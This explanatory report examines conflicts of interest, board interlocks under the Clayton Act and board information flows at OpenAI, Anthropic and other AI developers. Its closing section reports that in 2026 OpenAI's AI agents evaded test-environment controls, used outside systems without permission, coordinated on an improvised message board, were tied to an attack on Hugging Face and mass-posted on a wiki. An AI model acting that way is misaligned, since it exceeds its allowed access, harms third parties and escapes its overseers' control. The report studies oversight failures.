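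A listing would bring OpenAI under the federal rule on related-party transactions, and its first public filing would generally have to cover three financial years. That should reveal more about Helion. But under the rule, an interest doesn't count as material if it comes only from owning less than 10% of the other company, or from being a director there. In the chip example above, the chief executive owned 8% of the supplier, so the developer might not have to report a deal that made him $40 million. Altman's Stripe stake is worth $633 million but is far below 10% of the company, so it could be exempt too. OpenAI could choose to publish more than the rule requires, and the SEC could ask it to.

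### Selling the holding or leaving the job

Selling a stake removes the financial interest completely, so the company no longer has to monitor every meeting. Altman had sold his Reddit shares by the end of 2025, so he no longer has a financial reason to favor Reddit when the partnership comes up for renewal. But a sale does not reverse any gain from an earlier deal.

Selling shares in a private company can be difficult. Few people may want to buy $1.7 billion of Helion stock, and a hurried sale by its best-known investor could alarm the others. The seller may also owe a lot of tax. American officials who must sell shares to avoid a conflict can postpone capital gains tax, but company executives have no comparable relief. In a blind trust, someone else manages the investments without telling the owner what they are. This helps little if the trust keeps the original shares, because the owner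 still knows about them.

Resigning from one position removes only part of the conflict. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 as Helion and OpenAI explored a larger deal. He no longer owed a director's duties to both companies, but he could still gain from his Helion shares. To remove the conflict entirely, he would have had to sell the shares or leave OpenAI, or the two companies would have had to stop doing business with each other.

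Someone with a part-time role can leave more easily over a conflict of interest. Jason Matheny, then chief executive of the research organization RAND, left Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in December 2023 to avoid potential conflicts with RAND's policy work. The trust lost a well-qualified member, but it did not have to decide case by case which discussions he could attend.

### Anthropic's trustees and its business partners

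Anthropic gives its trustees no shares, which prevents one kind of conflict of interest. If trustees owned shares, they would have a conflict whenever a decision could affect the company's share price. Those decisions include nearly everything the trust exists to influence, such as who should sit on the board, so recusal would be almost useless.

The trust's ban on shares is narrower than the phrase "financially disinterested" suggests. The reporter Weinberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, writes that trustees receive hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and often attend board meetings. A trustee may also have investments or an employer that Anthropic's decisions affect. Altman has no direct equity in OpenAI either, and all of his disputed interests are in other companies. A trustee with a large stake in a chip supplier would have a similar conflict, so the trust also needs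 a disclosure procedure.

The ban also covers only the trustees. Anthropic's directors and founders can own shares, and the company manages their conflicts with the same methods as other developers. By contrast, OpenAI Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, and not "any other interest", when they make safety decisions, according to a memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025). The directors still have their outside interests, however, and choosing an energy supplier would not normally count as a safety decision.

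The contracts that Anthropic filed with its prospectus show mixed interests on a larger scale, mostly between companies. Broadcom supplies chips to Anthropic and also finances the rent for them. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes, or promises to pay later, in place of cash. The notes normally carry 9% interest, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If Anthropic used the full amount, the first year's interest would be about $3.8 billion. Google and Amazon both sell computing power to Anthropic. Google can also tie $30 billion of funding to Anthropic's revenue, and Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12%.

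A partner that both supplies Anthropic and owns shares in it can gain more from charging a high price than it loses as a shareholder. If a supplier with a 12% stake overcharged Anthropic by $100 million, it would lose roughly $12 million through its shares and come out about $88 million ahead. Anthropic reduces partners' influence by issuing most of them Class N shares, which normally have no votes. Those partners can't use these shares to elect a director who would favor their contracts, but Anthropic's need for chips still gives them plenty of bargaining power.

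Non-voting shares may also reduce what Anthropic has to report. The federal rule's 5% threshold for investors counts only voting shares, so a partner with a larger non-voting stake could fall outside it. Anthropic had to file these agreements anyway because they are important contracts, but it blacked out the chip prices, the revenue targets behind Google's funding and other terms that it regards as private and not material. Readers who see that a supplier is also an investor therefore can't check whether Anthropic is paying it too much.

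Two of the filed agreements give Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the permanent right to vote shares that belong to two charities. If a shareholder vote concerned his own pay or position, he could vote those shares even though he has no financial interest in them. The company could deal with this by also counting the result without those shares.

### Can recusal work for someone with hundreds of investments?

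The nine companies on the court's list are about 2% of the 400 or more in which Altman had invested by 2024, and an audit committee can review nine relationships. The numbers alone therefore don't support critics who argue that recusal suits a person with one or two outside interests, but that an investor with hundreds would have to recuse themselves too often to run the company.

The range of those companies is a bigger problem, because they supply or develop energy, chips, payment systems, training data, consumer devices and drugs, and OpenAI must make strategic choices about most of these. Altman could recuse himself from every vote on a contract with Helion and still decide how much electricity OpenAI needs, or how optimistic to sound about fusion power. *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) indicates how much money such choices can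 involve.

In 2024 the *Journal* reported that Altman had invested in Apex Security, which aimed to sell security software to companies using products such as ChatGPT, and in Exowatt, which works on clean energy for AI data centers. Both companies could gain from OpenAI's growth without ever dealing with it, so a procedure that starts with a proposed transaction would not catch his interests in them. Nobody can remove every such interest, since anyone with a pension invested in technology shares has a small one. It becomes a concern when the holding is large and the executive's decisions can affect its value.

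Defenders reply that disclosure and approval by disinterested directors are enough. Bret Taylor, OpenAI's chair, said in 2024 that Altman had "consistently followed policies and been transparent about his investments" and that OpenAI carefully manages any potential conflicts. Many capable technology executives have invested in start-ups, and requiring them to sell everything would discourage some from taking the job. Their investments can also help the company, because an executive who knows a supplier well may spot a good deal early. If directors know all the facts and still want the deal, blocking it to avoid the appearance of a conflict could hurt the company.

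This reply is convincing for an isolated purchase with a clear market price. If Stripe charges OpenAI the same fees as similar customers, Altman's shares in Stripe do OpenAI little harm. It is much weaker for Helion, where the stake is a large part of his wealth, the price is very uncertain and the companies keep making new deals with each other. Directors can approve each deal on good grounds without considering whether OpenAI would have become so interested in this one fusion company under a different chief executive.

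A company could require executives to sell down large stakes in a supplier, rather than only recuse themselves, before it signs a major contract with that supplier. The rule could apply, for instance, when an executive owns more than 10% of the supplier or when the stake makes up more than a tenth of the executive's wealth. The Helion stake would exceed both limits, while the Cerebras stake would probably exceed neither. For smaller holdings, the company could publish a yearly list of recusals, showing when each began and who took over the decision. Investors could then see whether an executive had stepped aside at the start of the talks or only before the vote.

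## May a director also serve a rival, supplier, customer or investor?

American antitrust law bars one person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations if both are above a certain size. It has no general ban on directors who also work for a supplier, customer or investor, so companies handle those ties mainly through disclosure and recusal. Lawyers call it an interlock when the same person, or the same investor's representatives, serve at two companies. A lawful interlock at an AI developer can become unlawful even if nobody changes jobs, because a customer becomes a rival when either company launches a competing product.

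### How section 8 of the Clayton Act works

The ban is in section 8 of the Clayton Act, which Congress passed in 1914. A court doesn't need proof that the shared director passed on a secret or helped to fix prices, because the purpose of the law is to remove the opportunity. According to the U.S. Code's *Interlocking directorates and officers* (2024), the ban applies when:

- the same person is a director or officer of both corporations at the same time, counting only officers whom the board elected or chose;
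- the corporations are competitors, so that an agreement between them to stop competing would break antitrust law;
- each has capital, surplus and undivided profits (roughly, its net worth) above a threshold, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set at $54,402,000 for 2026.

Small overlaps are exempt. The test uses each company's "competing sales", meaning its revenue from products that compete with the other company's. One person may serve both companies if any of these is true:

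- either company's competing sales are below $5,440,200;
- either company's competing sales are below 2% of its own total sales;
- each company's competing sales are below 4% of its own total sales.

The dollar figures change every year with the size of the economy. The 2026 figures took effect on January 16, according to Cadwalader's *FTC Announces 2026 Thresholds for Merger Control Filings under HSR Act* (2026).

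Suppose one person is a director of two invented AI companies, Alder and Birch. Alder sells many AI products, including a popular coding assistant. Birch mostly sells translation software but also has a small coding assistant.

| Test | Alder | Birch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Net worth** | $3 billion | $200 million | Both above $54,402,000, so the ban can apply |
| **Sales of coding assistants** | $600 million | $9 million | Neither below $5,440,200 |
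| **Share of total sales** | 30% of $2 billion | 3% of $300 million | Neither below 2%, and only Birch below 4% |

No exemption applies, so the director has to leave one of the boards. If Birch had sold only $5 million of its coding assistant, the director could have stayed on both, even though Alder sold 120 times as much.

The test suits established products better than AI research. It counts sales in each company's last completed financial year, so a laboratory that hasn't started selling anything is exempt, however valuable its training methods are to a rival. A start-up with a net worth of $40 million is too small for the ban to apply. Section 8 also doesn't mention trustees. A member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust who joined a rival's board would be a director there but neither a director nor an officer of Anthropic.

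A director who was eligible when elected also gets a year's grace if a later change, such as a merger, makes the position unlawful. After that, the usual remedy is resignation. The law firm Skadden noted in 2021 that the federal government had not filed a lawsuit under section 8 for more than 40 years. Officials more often apply pressure without suing. In December 2024, after scrutiny from the Justice Department, the Chinese technology company Tencent removed two directors from the board of the games developer Epic Games and gave up its unilateral right to appoint directors or observers there.

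### Investors' representatives and board observers

Venture capital firms often have seats on several boards. A firm might put one partner on Alder's board and another on Birch's, so that no individual serves both companies. The U.S. Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission argued that a firm can still break the law by serving through agents. They made this argument in *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Courts have accepted versions of it, looking at the facts of each case to decide whether the investor is really the one serving as director. Owning shares in both companies, without a seat on either board, does not count as serving.

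Section 8 names only directors and officers, so whether it covers observers is disputed. The agencies argued that an observer may count as a director in some circumstances, such as when a company sends one to a meeting that its own director could not lawfully attend. This fits the law's purpose, since an observer without a vote can still hear a rival's product plans. But Congress did not include observers in the law, and companies need to know in advance which appointments are illegal.

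The agencies also argued that a resignation does not automatically end a case, because a former director may still have sensitive information. The law firm BCLP objected in *Disconnecting Companies* that the agencies had cited no case in support and had accepted resignations as a solution in the past. Two Republican members of the Federal Trade Commission agreed to the filing but objected, in a published statement, to its broader argument about unfair competition. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the commission's chair later that month.

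Musk's lawsuit raised the question of whether an observer counts as a director, but the judge did not decide it. Musk objected to Reid Hoffman, who had been a director of both OpenAI and Microsoft, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft executive who had been an observer at OpenAI. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said at a hearing that she had "significant concerns" about the pair, Fortune (2025) reported. But both had left their OpenAI roles before Musk added the claim in November 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) dismissed the claim because he could not show a present or threatened injury when he filed it.

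Musk's other antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft may still be heard, according to *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026). Until a court rules, a developer's safest course is to treat a rival's board observer like a rival's director.

### Directors with ties to rivals

Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. OpenAI said his departure would remove a potential conflict as Tesla became more focused on AI. Section 8 almost certainly did not require him to leave, because OpenAI was then a charity with no products to sell. But the two organizations competed for researchers, and Tesla had hired Andrej Karpathy from OpenAI in 2017.

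The conflict was probably not the only reason Musk left. Emails quoted in the District Court's order show that he had threatened five months earlier to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit. OpenAI has since said he also wanted control of it. A conflict of interest is a convenient public reason for a departure because neither side has to admit to a quarrel.

Shivon Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, stayed on OpenAI's board until March 2023, the month in which Musk started xAI. If she had remained, she would have been an OpenAI director working for the owner of a rival.

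Hoffman also left that March, after five years on the board. He had been a director of Microsoft since 2017, before it first invested in OpenAI, and had co-founded another chatbot developer, Inflection AI, in 2022. For about a year he had a senior role at three companies with overlapping AI businesses. Hoffman said he was leaving to avoid conflicts with his investments in companies that build on OpenAI's technology. Musk's lawyers later produced interviews in which Hoffman seemed unhappy about having had to leave.

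Anthropic executive Mike Krieger left the board of Figma, which makes design software, much faster. He resigned on April 14, 2026, with immediate effect. Figma's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) states that he had no disagreement with the company. The day he resigned, The Information reported that Anthropic's next model would come with design tools that could compete with Figma's main product, according to Shopifreaks' *Anthropic CPO Mike Krieger resigned from Figma’s board* (2026). Krieger had been on the board for less than a year, and Figma was a close partner that had built Claude into its software.

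Krieger could probably have stayed for a while without breaking section 8. Anthropic's new tools had no sales in its last completed financial year, and even a successful design product might bring in less than 2% of Anthropic's revenue. The one-year grace period might also have protected him. But he would still have owed Figma loyalty as a director while working for a company that planned to compete with it. If Figma's board had discussed how to respond to Anthropic, one of its most important decisions, he would have had to leave the room.

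The Information compared Krieger's exit from Figma's board with that of Eric Schmidt, who left Apple's board in 2009 while running Google, 11 months after Google's Android software first appeared on a phone. Steve Jobs, Apple's chief executive, had publicly accused Schmidt of helping Google develop phones that resembled the iPhone. Krieger left before Anthropic released its product, which gave Figma less reason for suspicion, but Anthropic must have been developing it while he was still a director.

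Donald Harrison, a Google executive, has served on SpaceX's board since 2015, when SpaceX did not develop AI models. In February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI, whose Grok models compete with Google's Gemini. Section 8 could apply if Harrison is an officer chosen by Google's board, or if a court decided that Google, a SpaceX investor, was serving on the board through him. The sales exemptions might still permit the arrangement.

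If the purchase first made the companies competitors, any grace period would end in February 2027. It could end sooner if shareholders re-elected Harrison after the purchase, because the grace period protects only someone who was eligible when elected. Section 8 has no exception for independent directors, so SpaceX's finding that he is independent under stock exchange rules would not help.

### Directors who run customers or suppliers

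Section 8 doesn't cover a director who runs a customer or supplier unless the two companies also compete. Several outside directors at AI developers have had such ties, and some of their companies also compete with the developer.

Bret Taylor, the chair of both OpenAI boards, co-founded and runs Sierra, which sells companies AI agents for customer service. Sierra uses models from OpenAI and others, so it gains from low prices and early access to new models. OpenAI also sells tools that businesses can use to build their own agents, including for customer service.

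Even if a court regarded OpenAI and Sierra as competitors, the 2% exemption would probably apply. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so it could have earned up to about $260 million from competing products and still been exempt. A product line of that size would be minor for OpenAI but a serious threat to a start-up like Sierra. Because the exempt amount rises with a company's revenue, section 8 gives less protection against an interlock between a small company and a much larger rival.

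Adam D'Angelo, another OpenAI director, runs Quora, whose Poe service gives subscribers access to chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Quora therefore buys from OpenAI and competes with ChatGPT for subscribers. In October 2023 Poe began paying people who created its popular bots. Two weeks later OpenAI announced custom versions of ChatGPT and a store for them. Eleven days after that, D'Angelo voted with three other directors to dismiss Sam Altman.

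Some commentators suspected that the store had influenced D'Angelo's vote. There is no good evidence for this, but the suspicion itself was damaging. An outside director may need to make an unpopular decision at short notice, and having a competing business makes it easy for opponents to question the director's motives.

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, co-founded Gray Swan, which tests AI models for weaknesses and sells protection against attacks. OpenAI used Gray Swan's platform in early 2025 to test how easily people could get the o3-mini model to break its rules. Other developers, including Anthropic, have also used Gray Swan's tests. Kolter's committee may have to judge an OpenAI model partly on evidence from a company he helped found, and if the committee asked for more outside testing, Gray Swan could win some of the work.

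Kolter's research on such attacks is also a good reason to have him on the committee. The people who best understand how to test models often work for firms that sell tests. OpenAI could keep his expertise and reduce the conflict by having other committee members choose the testing firms and approve their fees.

OpenAI has not published its full conflict-of-interest policy, so outsiders can't tell whether Taylor sees OpenAI's plans for customer-service agents, whether D'Angelo joins discussions of ChatGPT subscriptions, or who reviews Gray Swan's work when Kolter steps aside.

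Jay Kreps was a director of Anthropic from 2024 until May 2026 and ran Confluent, whose software moves data between a company's systems in real time. Confluent's customers can connect that data to Claude or to rival models. This tie was looser than Taylor's or D'Angelo's because Confluent did not depend on any one model or sell a chatbot.

In December 2025 IBM agreed to buy Confluent for $11 billion. IBM has its own AI models, called Granite, and also offers Claude in some of its software. A takeover like this can give a director a tie to a rival that he did not have when he joined the board. The sale may have had nothing to do with Kreps's resignation from Anthropic's board five months later.

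### Investors' seats and Microsoft's observer

Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI by November 2023 but had no seat on its board, and it learned of Altman's dismissal only shortly before the public did. When Altman returned, OpenAI gave Microsoft a non-voting observer's seat, which Templeton took. Microsoft could then hear about a crisis before it became public.

Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, saying that it no longer needed the role and that OpenAI's new board had made good progress. Regulators in the United States and Europe were examining the partnership at the time, which probably influenced the decision. Three weeks later, Microsoft's annual report listed OpenAI as a competitor for the first time.

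Microsoft still had other sources of information about OpenAI after giving up the seat. OpenAI said it would hold regular meetings with its main partners and investors instead, and Microsoft still supplied OpenAI's computing power and had access to its models. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies' contracts gave them various rights, including consultation rights and some control over the developers. The staff warned that the partnerships could give the cloud companies sensitive technical and business information that others lacked.

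Even if shared directors were banned, therefore, much information would still pass between developers and their investors. Google, a rival of Anthropic, has no seat on its board, for example, but can learn a lot about how much Anthropic plans to grow by supplying it with chips and computing power.

Some investors get a vote on the board. Yasmin Razavi of Spark Capital joined Anthropic's board after Spark led a $450 million funding round in May 2023. As a director she owes her duty to Anthropic, but Spark, her employer, profits from its Anthropic shares. The two companies' interests usually align because both benefit if Anthropic grows. They can differ over when to sell shares, or whether to delay a profitable model for safety reasons.

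Spark does not develop AI models itself, so Razavi's seat does not break section 8. A problem could arise if Spark also had a partner on a rival's board. Two months before the Anthropic round, Spark had co-led a funding round for Adept, a start-up that was building AI agents. Roelof Botha's seat at SpaceX raises a similar question, because his firm, Sequoia, has also invested in OpenAI. Sequoia has no partner on OpenAI's board, so the two companies share an investor rather than a director. The law professor Mark Lemley and two colleagues found that, across American industry, many of the directors whom rivals share have ties to investors with stakes in both companies (*Study Finds Competitors Share Directors More Often Than Previously Known*).

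OpenAI has limited what investors can learn instead of forbidding them to invest elsewhere. In a statement to the court, Altman denied telling investors in the October 2024 funding round that they could not back competitors. He said OpenAI had warned those with continuing access to confidential information that they would lose that access if they made "non-passive investments" in a competitor. This seems a sensible compromise, because an investor can own shares in two rivals without having access to both companies' plans. xAI still raised money from some of OpenAI's investors.

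### Do shared directors carry secrets between companies?

*Leaky Director Networks and Innovation Herding* (Cabezon and Hoberg, 2026) studied 4,260 listed American companies between 1990 and 2019. It counted two companies as direct competitors if the product descriptions in their annual reports were among the most similar 1% of pairs. Despite section 8 of the Clayton Act, 18.3% of the companies had a director who also served on the board of at least one direct competitor.

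For each company, Cabezon and Hoberg measured what proportion of the possible pairs among its competitors had a director in common. Where this proportion was higher, companies' products became more alike, and their profitability and market value fell. They also spent more on research but did not get stronger innovations from it. This is consistent with ideas leaking and companies spending money to catch up with one another.

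Weak companies might choose different kinds of directors from strong ones, so the study also used two outside changes. In 2004 the proxy adviser ISS began to oppose directors with more than six board seats, or more than three for chief executives, which changed how many directors competitors shared. Nine states also changed their laws, at different times, to let companies waive their claims to business opportunities. This reduced the legal risk for a director who took an idea to another company. The harmful effects were stronger where more of a company's competitors came under these laws.

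Cabezon and Hoberg then followed 699 technologies through the annual reports. A company was more likely to mention a technology if its direct competitors had mentioned it the year before. The link was stronger where competitors shared more directors, and stronger still where waivers were also legal.

The rule in the ISS test also affected how busy directors were, so any improvement in companies afterwards may have come from directors paying more attention rather than leaking less. The waiver test does not have this problem, and the results for individual technologies are hard to explain without some flow of information. Still, nobody observed a director passing on a secret, and a mention of a technology in an annual report is only a rough sign that the company uses it.

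Companies might be expected to stop sharing directors if it hurts them. An earlier draft by Cabezon and Hoberg explains why they may not, using a model with four competitors and two technologies. Two of the companies discover the first technology and the other two discover the second. Turning a technology into a product has a cost, *d*, and profit depends on how many companies sell that product. If *M* stands for the size of the market, a company's profit is:

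| Situation | Formula | Profit if *M* = 900 and *d* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| **No company shares directors** | *M*/9 − *d* | 90 |
| **All four share directors** | 2*M*/25 − 2*d* | 52 |
| **The other three share directors, but this company does not** | *M*/25 − *d* | 26 |

All four companies would earn the most if none of them shared directors. But once the others do, a company that stays out earns a profit of only 26, compared with 52 if it joins. Its technology still leaks through the rival that discovered the same thing, and it learns nothing in return. No single company can fix this by changing its own board, which is a good argument for a legal ban on sharing directors.

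Poberejsky, in *Interlocking directorates, competition, and innovation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the companies themselves. Losing a director shared with a competitor reduced returns by 3 percentage points, while sharing one was associated with 17% more innovation and 30% higher quality, as measured by patents. Poberejsky attributes this to directors steering rivals away from each other's markets, so the companies duplicate less research. That may please shareholders, but customers lose some of the benefit of competition.

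The two studies differ on whether shared directors make rivals' products more or less alike, so the effect on innovation is uncertain. Neither result supports letting rivals share directors, however, because either secrets leak or competition weakens. *On the Purpose of New Board Overlap Enabled by Corporate Opportunity Waivers* (2026) notes that researchers have struggled to produce convincing evidence on whether board overlap limits competition, partly because companies choose their own directors.

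AI could be more exposed to leaks than the average industry in these studies. According to the draft, among a typical company's competitors, about 1.2% of possible pairs shared a director. Four leading AI developers would form six pairs, so one director shared by two of them would connect 17% of the pairs. Developers also depend heavily on secret research, and a director can remember a useful idea, such as a cheaper way to train a model, without taking any documents.

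### Experienced directors in a small field

Strict rules would exclude some of the people who understand AI best. Few people have helped to run a large AI developer, and most of them still work for one, have invested in one or have started a company that uses its models. OpenAI argued in Musk's case that experienced venture investors bring management and financial expertise to a young business. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Interlocking Boards Lead to Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Innovation* (2023) describes how directors with several seats can also spread useful knowledge between companies.

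Cabezon and Hoberg's results suggest a way to get much of this benefit with less risk. They also looked at companies whose products were related but not similar enough to compete directly. When these companies shared more directors, the effects reversed: their products became more distinct, their profits and market values rose, and their patents were more valuable. By this reasoning, a drug company's chief executive, such as Vas Narasimhan on Anthropic's board, is a better choice than an executive of another AI developer. Narasimhan can explain how a regulated industry tests dangerous products, and he doesn't run a rival chatbot business that could use what he learns.

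Leaks about safety can benefit the public. For example, it would help if a director told other developers that a common test fails to detect sabotage by AI agents. But the same director might also pass on a method that makes models more capable, and the studies do not distinguish between these two kinds of leak. Developers can share safety findings more reliably by publishing them or through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group set up partly for this purpose, and neither requires giving a rival's director access to the board's other papers.

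## What do part-time directors get to know, and what may they pass on?

Part-time directors learn most of what they know about an AI developer from its managers. The law lets them demand more information, but that helps only when they suspect something is missing. They must keep most of what they learn confidential, although they can sometimes share it with the investor or body that put them on the board.

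### How information reaches the board

The chair usually agrees the agenda with the chief executive, and managers write the board papers. Managers therefore choose which test results go into the summary, which go into an appendix and which the directors never see. A problem can go unreported without anyone being dishonest. A team leader may believe an odd result has a harmless explanation, or an executive may cut it to keep the paper short.

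Suppose researchers' warnings have to go through a team leader, an executive and the chief executive to reach the board, and each of them passes on 70% of the warnings they receive. Only 34% of the warnings would reach the board. A separate channel that picked up 30% of all warnings, regardless of what the managers did, would raise that to 54%.

Boards can get information from several sources besides senior management:

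- Directors can talk to researchers without an executive in the room. But a visitor may not know whom to ask, and staff may worry about what happens to them afterwards.
- Internal auditors are employees who check the company's controls and report to the board.
- Outside advisers, such as lawyers or model testers, can investigate for the board. The audit committee of a listed American company has a right to hire advisers at the company's expense. Federal rules give safety committees no such right, so it depends on what the company grants them.
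- Whistleblowers can report through a hotline, or through the channel that California's SB 53 requires. The company may pass SB 53 reports to directors only once a quarter, which is too slow for an emergency.

Directors can also refuse to decide until they have seen more. When OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee independent in 2024, it said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations. Peters reported in *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board* that the committee could delay a launch. According to Not For Private Gain, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit that it had many times asked for information or more data before its final review, and that this had delayed models. A request for data is easier to make than a formal objection, and managers have a reason to respond quickly if the release depends on the answer.

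### Who has a right to see the records?

A director of a Delaware corporation may examine its books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the role. If the company refuses, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. Texas gives SpaceX's directors a similar right. It normally extends to the company's legal advice, which shareholders can rarely see.

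This is a strong right, but directors rarely go to court over it, because suing the company would usually end their working relationship with its managers. A director also has to know roughly what to ask for. The right covers only existing records, such as test reports, and doesn't let a director have staff run a new test.

The right also covers only the corporation on whose board the director sits. Kolter and Paul Christiano are directors of the OpenAI Foundation, but OpenAI Group develops the models. Fortune (2025) reported that Kolter's access to the Group's board meetings and safety information comes from OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General.

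Board observers and advisers have only the access their contracts give them. An observer's contract usually lets the company withhold papers or ask the observer to leave a meeting, either to protect trade secrets and legal advice or because of a conflict of interest.

Members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust don't have a director's right to inspect company records. Under the terms that Anthropic's lawyers described in 2023, however, the trust is entitled to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company. Trustees also often attend board meetings, according to Weinberg's reporting. If the board stopped inviting them, they could question the directors they had elected and replace any who would not answer.

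### What OpenAI's directors did not know in 2023

When four directors dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, 2023 for a lack of candor, they gave no examples. Helen Toner, one of the four, gave three in a podcast interview in May 2024:

- The board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and learned about it on Twitter.
- Altman had not told the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that carried the company's name.
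- On several occasions Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

OpenAI has said that Altman held the fund only temporarily and had no financial interest in it. The complaint about safety processes is the most serious, because directors who are misinformed about the safeguards can't tell whether a release is safe.

Much of the evidence against Altman reached the outside directors from inside the company. Ilya Sutskever, who was both a director and OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, said in an October 2025 deposition that he had written them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Many of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before Altman's dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’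 OpenAI Chat With Musk*. For much of that year, the outside directors apparently did not know how serious their fellow director's doubts were.

OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents, but OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the dismissal followed a breakdown in trust and did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. It found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It also found that the board had rushed the decision, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

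The finding about safety is narrow. Directors can dismiss a chief executive because they don't believe what he tells them, even if they haven't identified a dangerous product. Their distrust still matters for safety, because they would need accurate information from him to judge the next release.

Witnesses in Musk's case gave more detail in May 2026. Toner testified that she first saw ChatGPT in screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed", Robertson and Lopatto reported for The Verge. Tasha McCauley, another of the four, said the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She described lies, repeated crises and resistance to oversight, The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Murati said she was concerned about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej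 Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026).

Musk's lawyers also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, as a paid expert on charities. They asked him to assume that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Schizer said that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, and that a chief executive must give the board complete and reliable information. That standard is sensible, but Schizer did not testify about whether the events had happened.

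Altman disagrees with the former directors about what went wrong. According to Lopatto, he testified that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board and that its members had refused to explain how he had not been candid. In *The Economist* in 2024, Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, who joined the board after the crisis and oversaw the review, rejected Toner's and McCauley's criticisms. They wrote that ChatGPT began as a research project and used a model that had been available for more than eight months.

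Taylor and Summers have a fair point about how risky that launch looked at the time, and a board does not need to hear about every product. But outside directors could have judged the risk themselves only if someone had told them about the launch. The jury's verdict for OpenAI did not settle whether Altman had misled the board, because Musk's claims did not depend on that question.

The hurried process that WilmerHale criticized also reflects how little the outside directors could do on their own. They had no investigators, and asking managers for more records might have alerted Altman. Toner has said they expected him to do everything he could to stop them if he found out. A board that already had its own lawyer and a small independent staff could have checked the memo's claims and asked Altman to respond before it voted.

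### When did the directors learn about the 2026 incidents?

In 2026 OpenAI's AI agents repeatedly got around the controls on their test environments and used outside computer systems without permission. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to know when its directors first heard about this. The company's own accounts show much more about which employees knew:

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew |
|---|---|
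| **Late May** | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| **June 27** | On-call staff linked a security alert to a test in which agents were using the message board, and advised that the test could continue |
| **July 5** | Staff opened a security incident, but the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or its significance |
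| **July 19–20** | Staff investigated a new alert and connected the agents to the attack on Hugging Face |
| **July 21** | OpenAI announced its involvement and said that it was regularly briefing the Safety and Security Committee |

The entries for June and July 5, which come from the technical report OpenAI published in August, are the most worrying because the on-call staff's discovery had still not reached the leaders of the response eight days later. If it did not reach them, it probably did not reach a committee of part-time directors through the same managers either. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that weaknesses in how the company responded to early warnings and passed them on contributed to the incident.

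OpenAI's July 21 announcement (2026) shows that the committee knew of the problem by then, about eight weeks after the internal team noticed it. The committee may have heard earlier, since the announcement refers to briefings on the new security controls and their impact but does not date the first one. In September, Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures, and asked OpenAI to explain this in its annual report on its mission.

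OpenAI's written procedures leave the same question open. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says that the company's incident plan sets out how to judge an incident's severity and notify "appropriate internal teams". Staff must present material changes to the framework to the Safety and Security Committee, but the framework's section on incidents doesn't mention the committee. The full incident plan, which is not public, may mention it.

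The European Union's code of practice requires developers that have signed it to report a serious cybersecurity breach to regulators within five days of becoming aware of it, and serious harm to people, property or the environment within fifteen, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. A director could reasonably expect to hear about such incidents at least as quickly as a regulator.

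It is also unclear whether OpenAI's directors were told about a separate incident, in which the company's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a disused German wiki. OpenAI officials learned of it weeks before it became public and tried to keep it secret, according to *OpenAI attempted to hide rogue AI agent behavior* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Taipei Times. OpenAI said it had treated the episode as misbehavior similar to cases it had already shared, and a spokesperson said its legal team had not discouraged an investigation. The published accounts don't mention the directors. If the directors knew, they should explain why they accepted the silence; otherwise, managers kept the incident from the people meant to oversee them.

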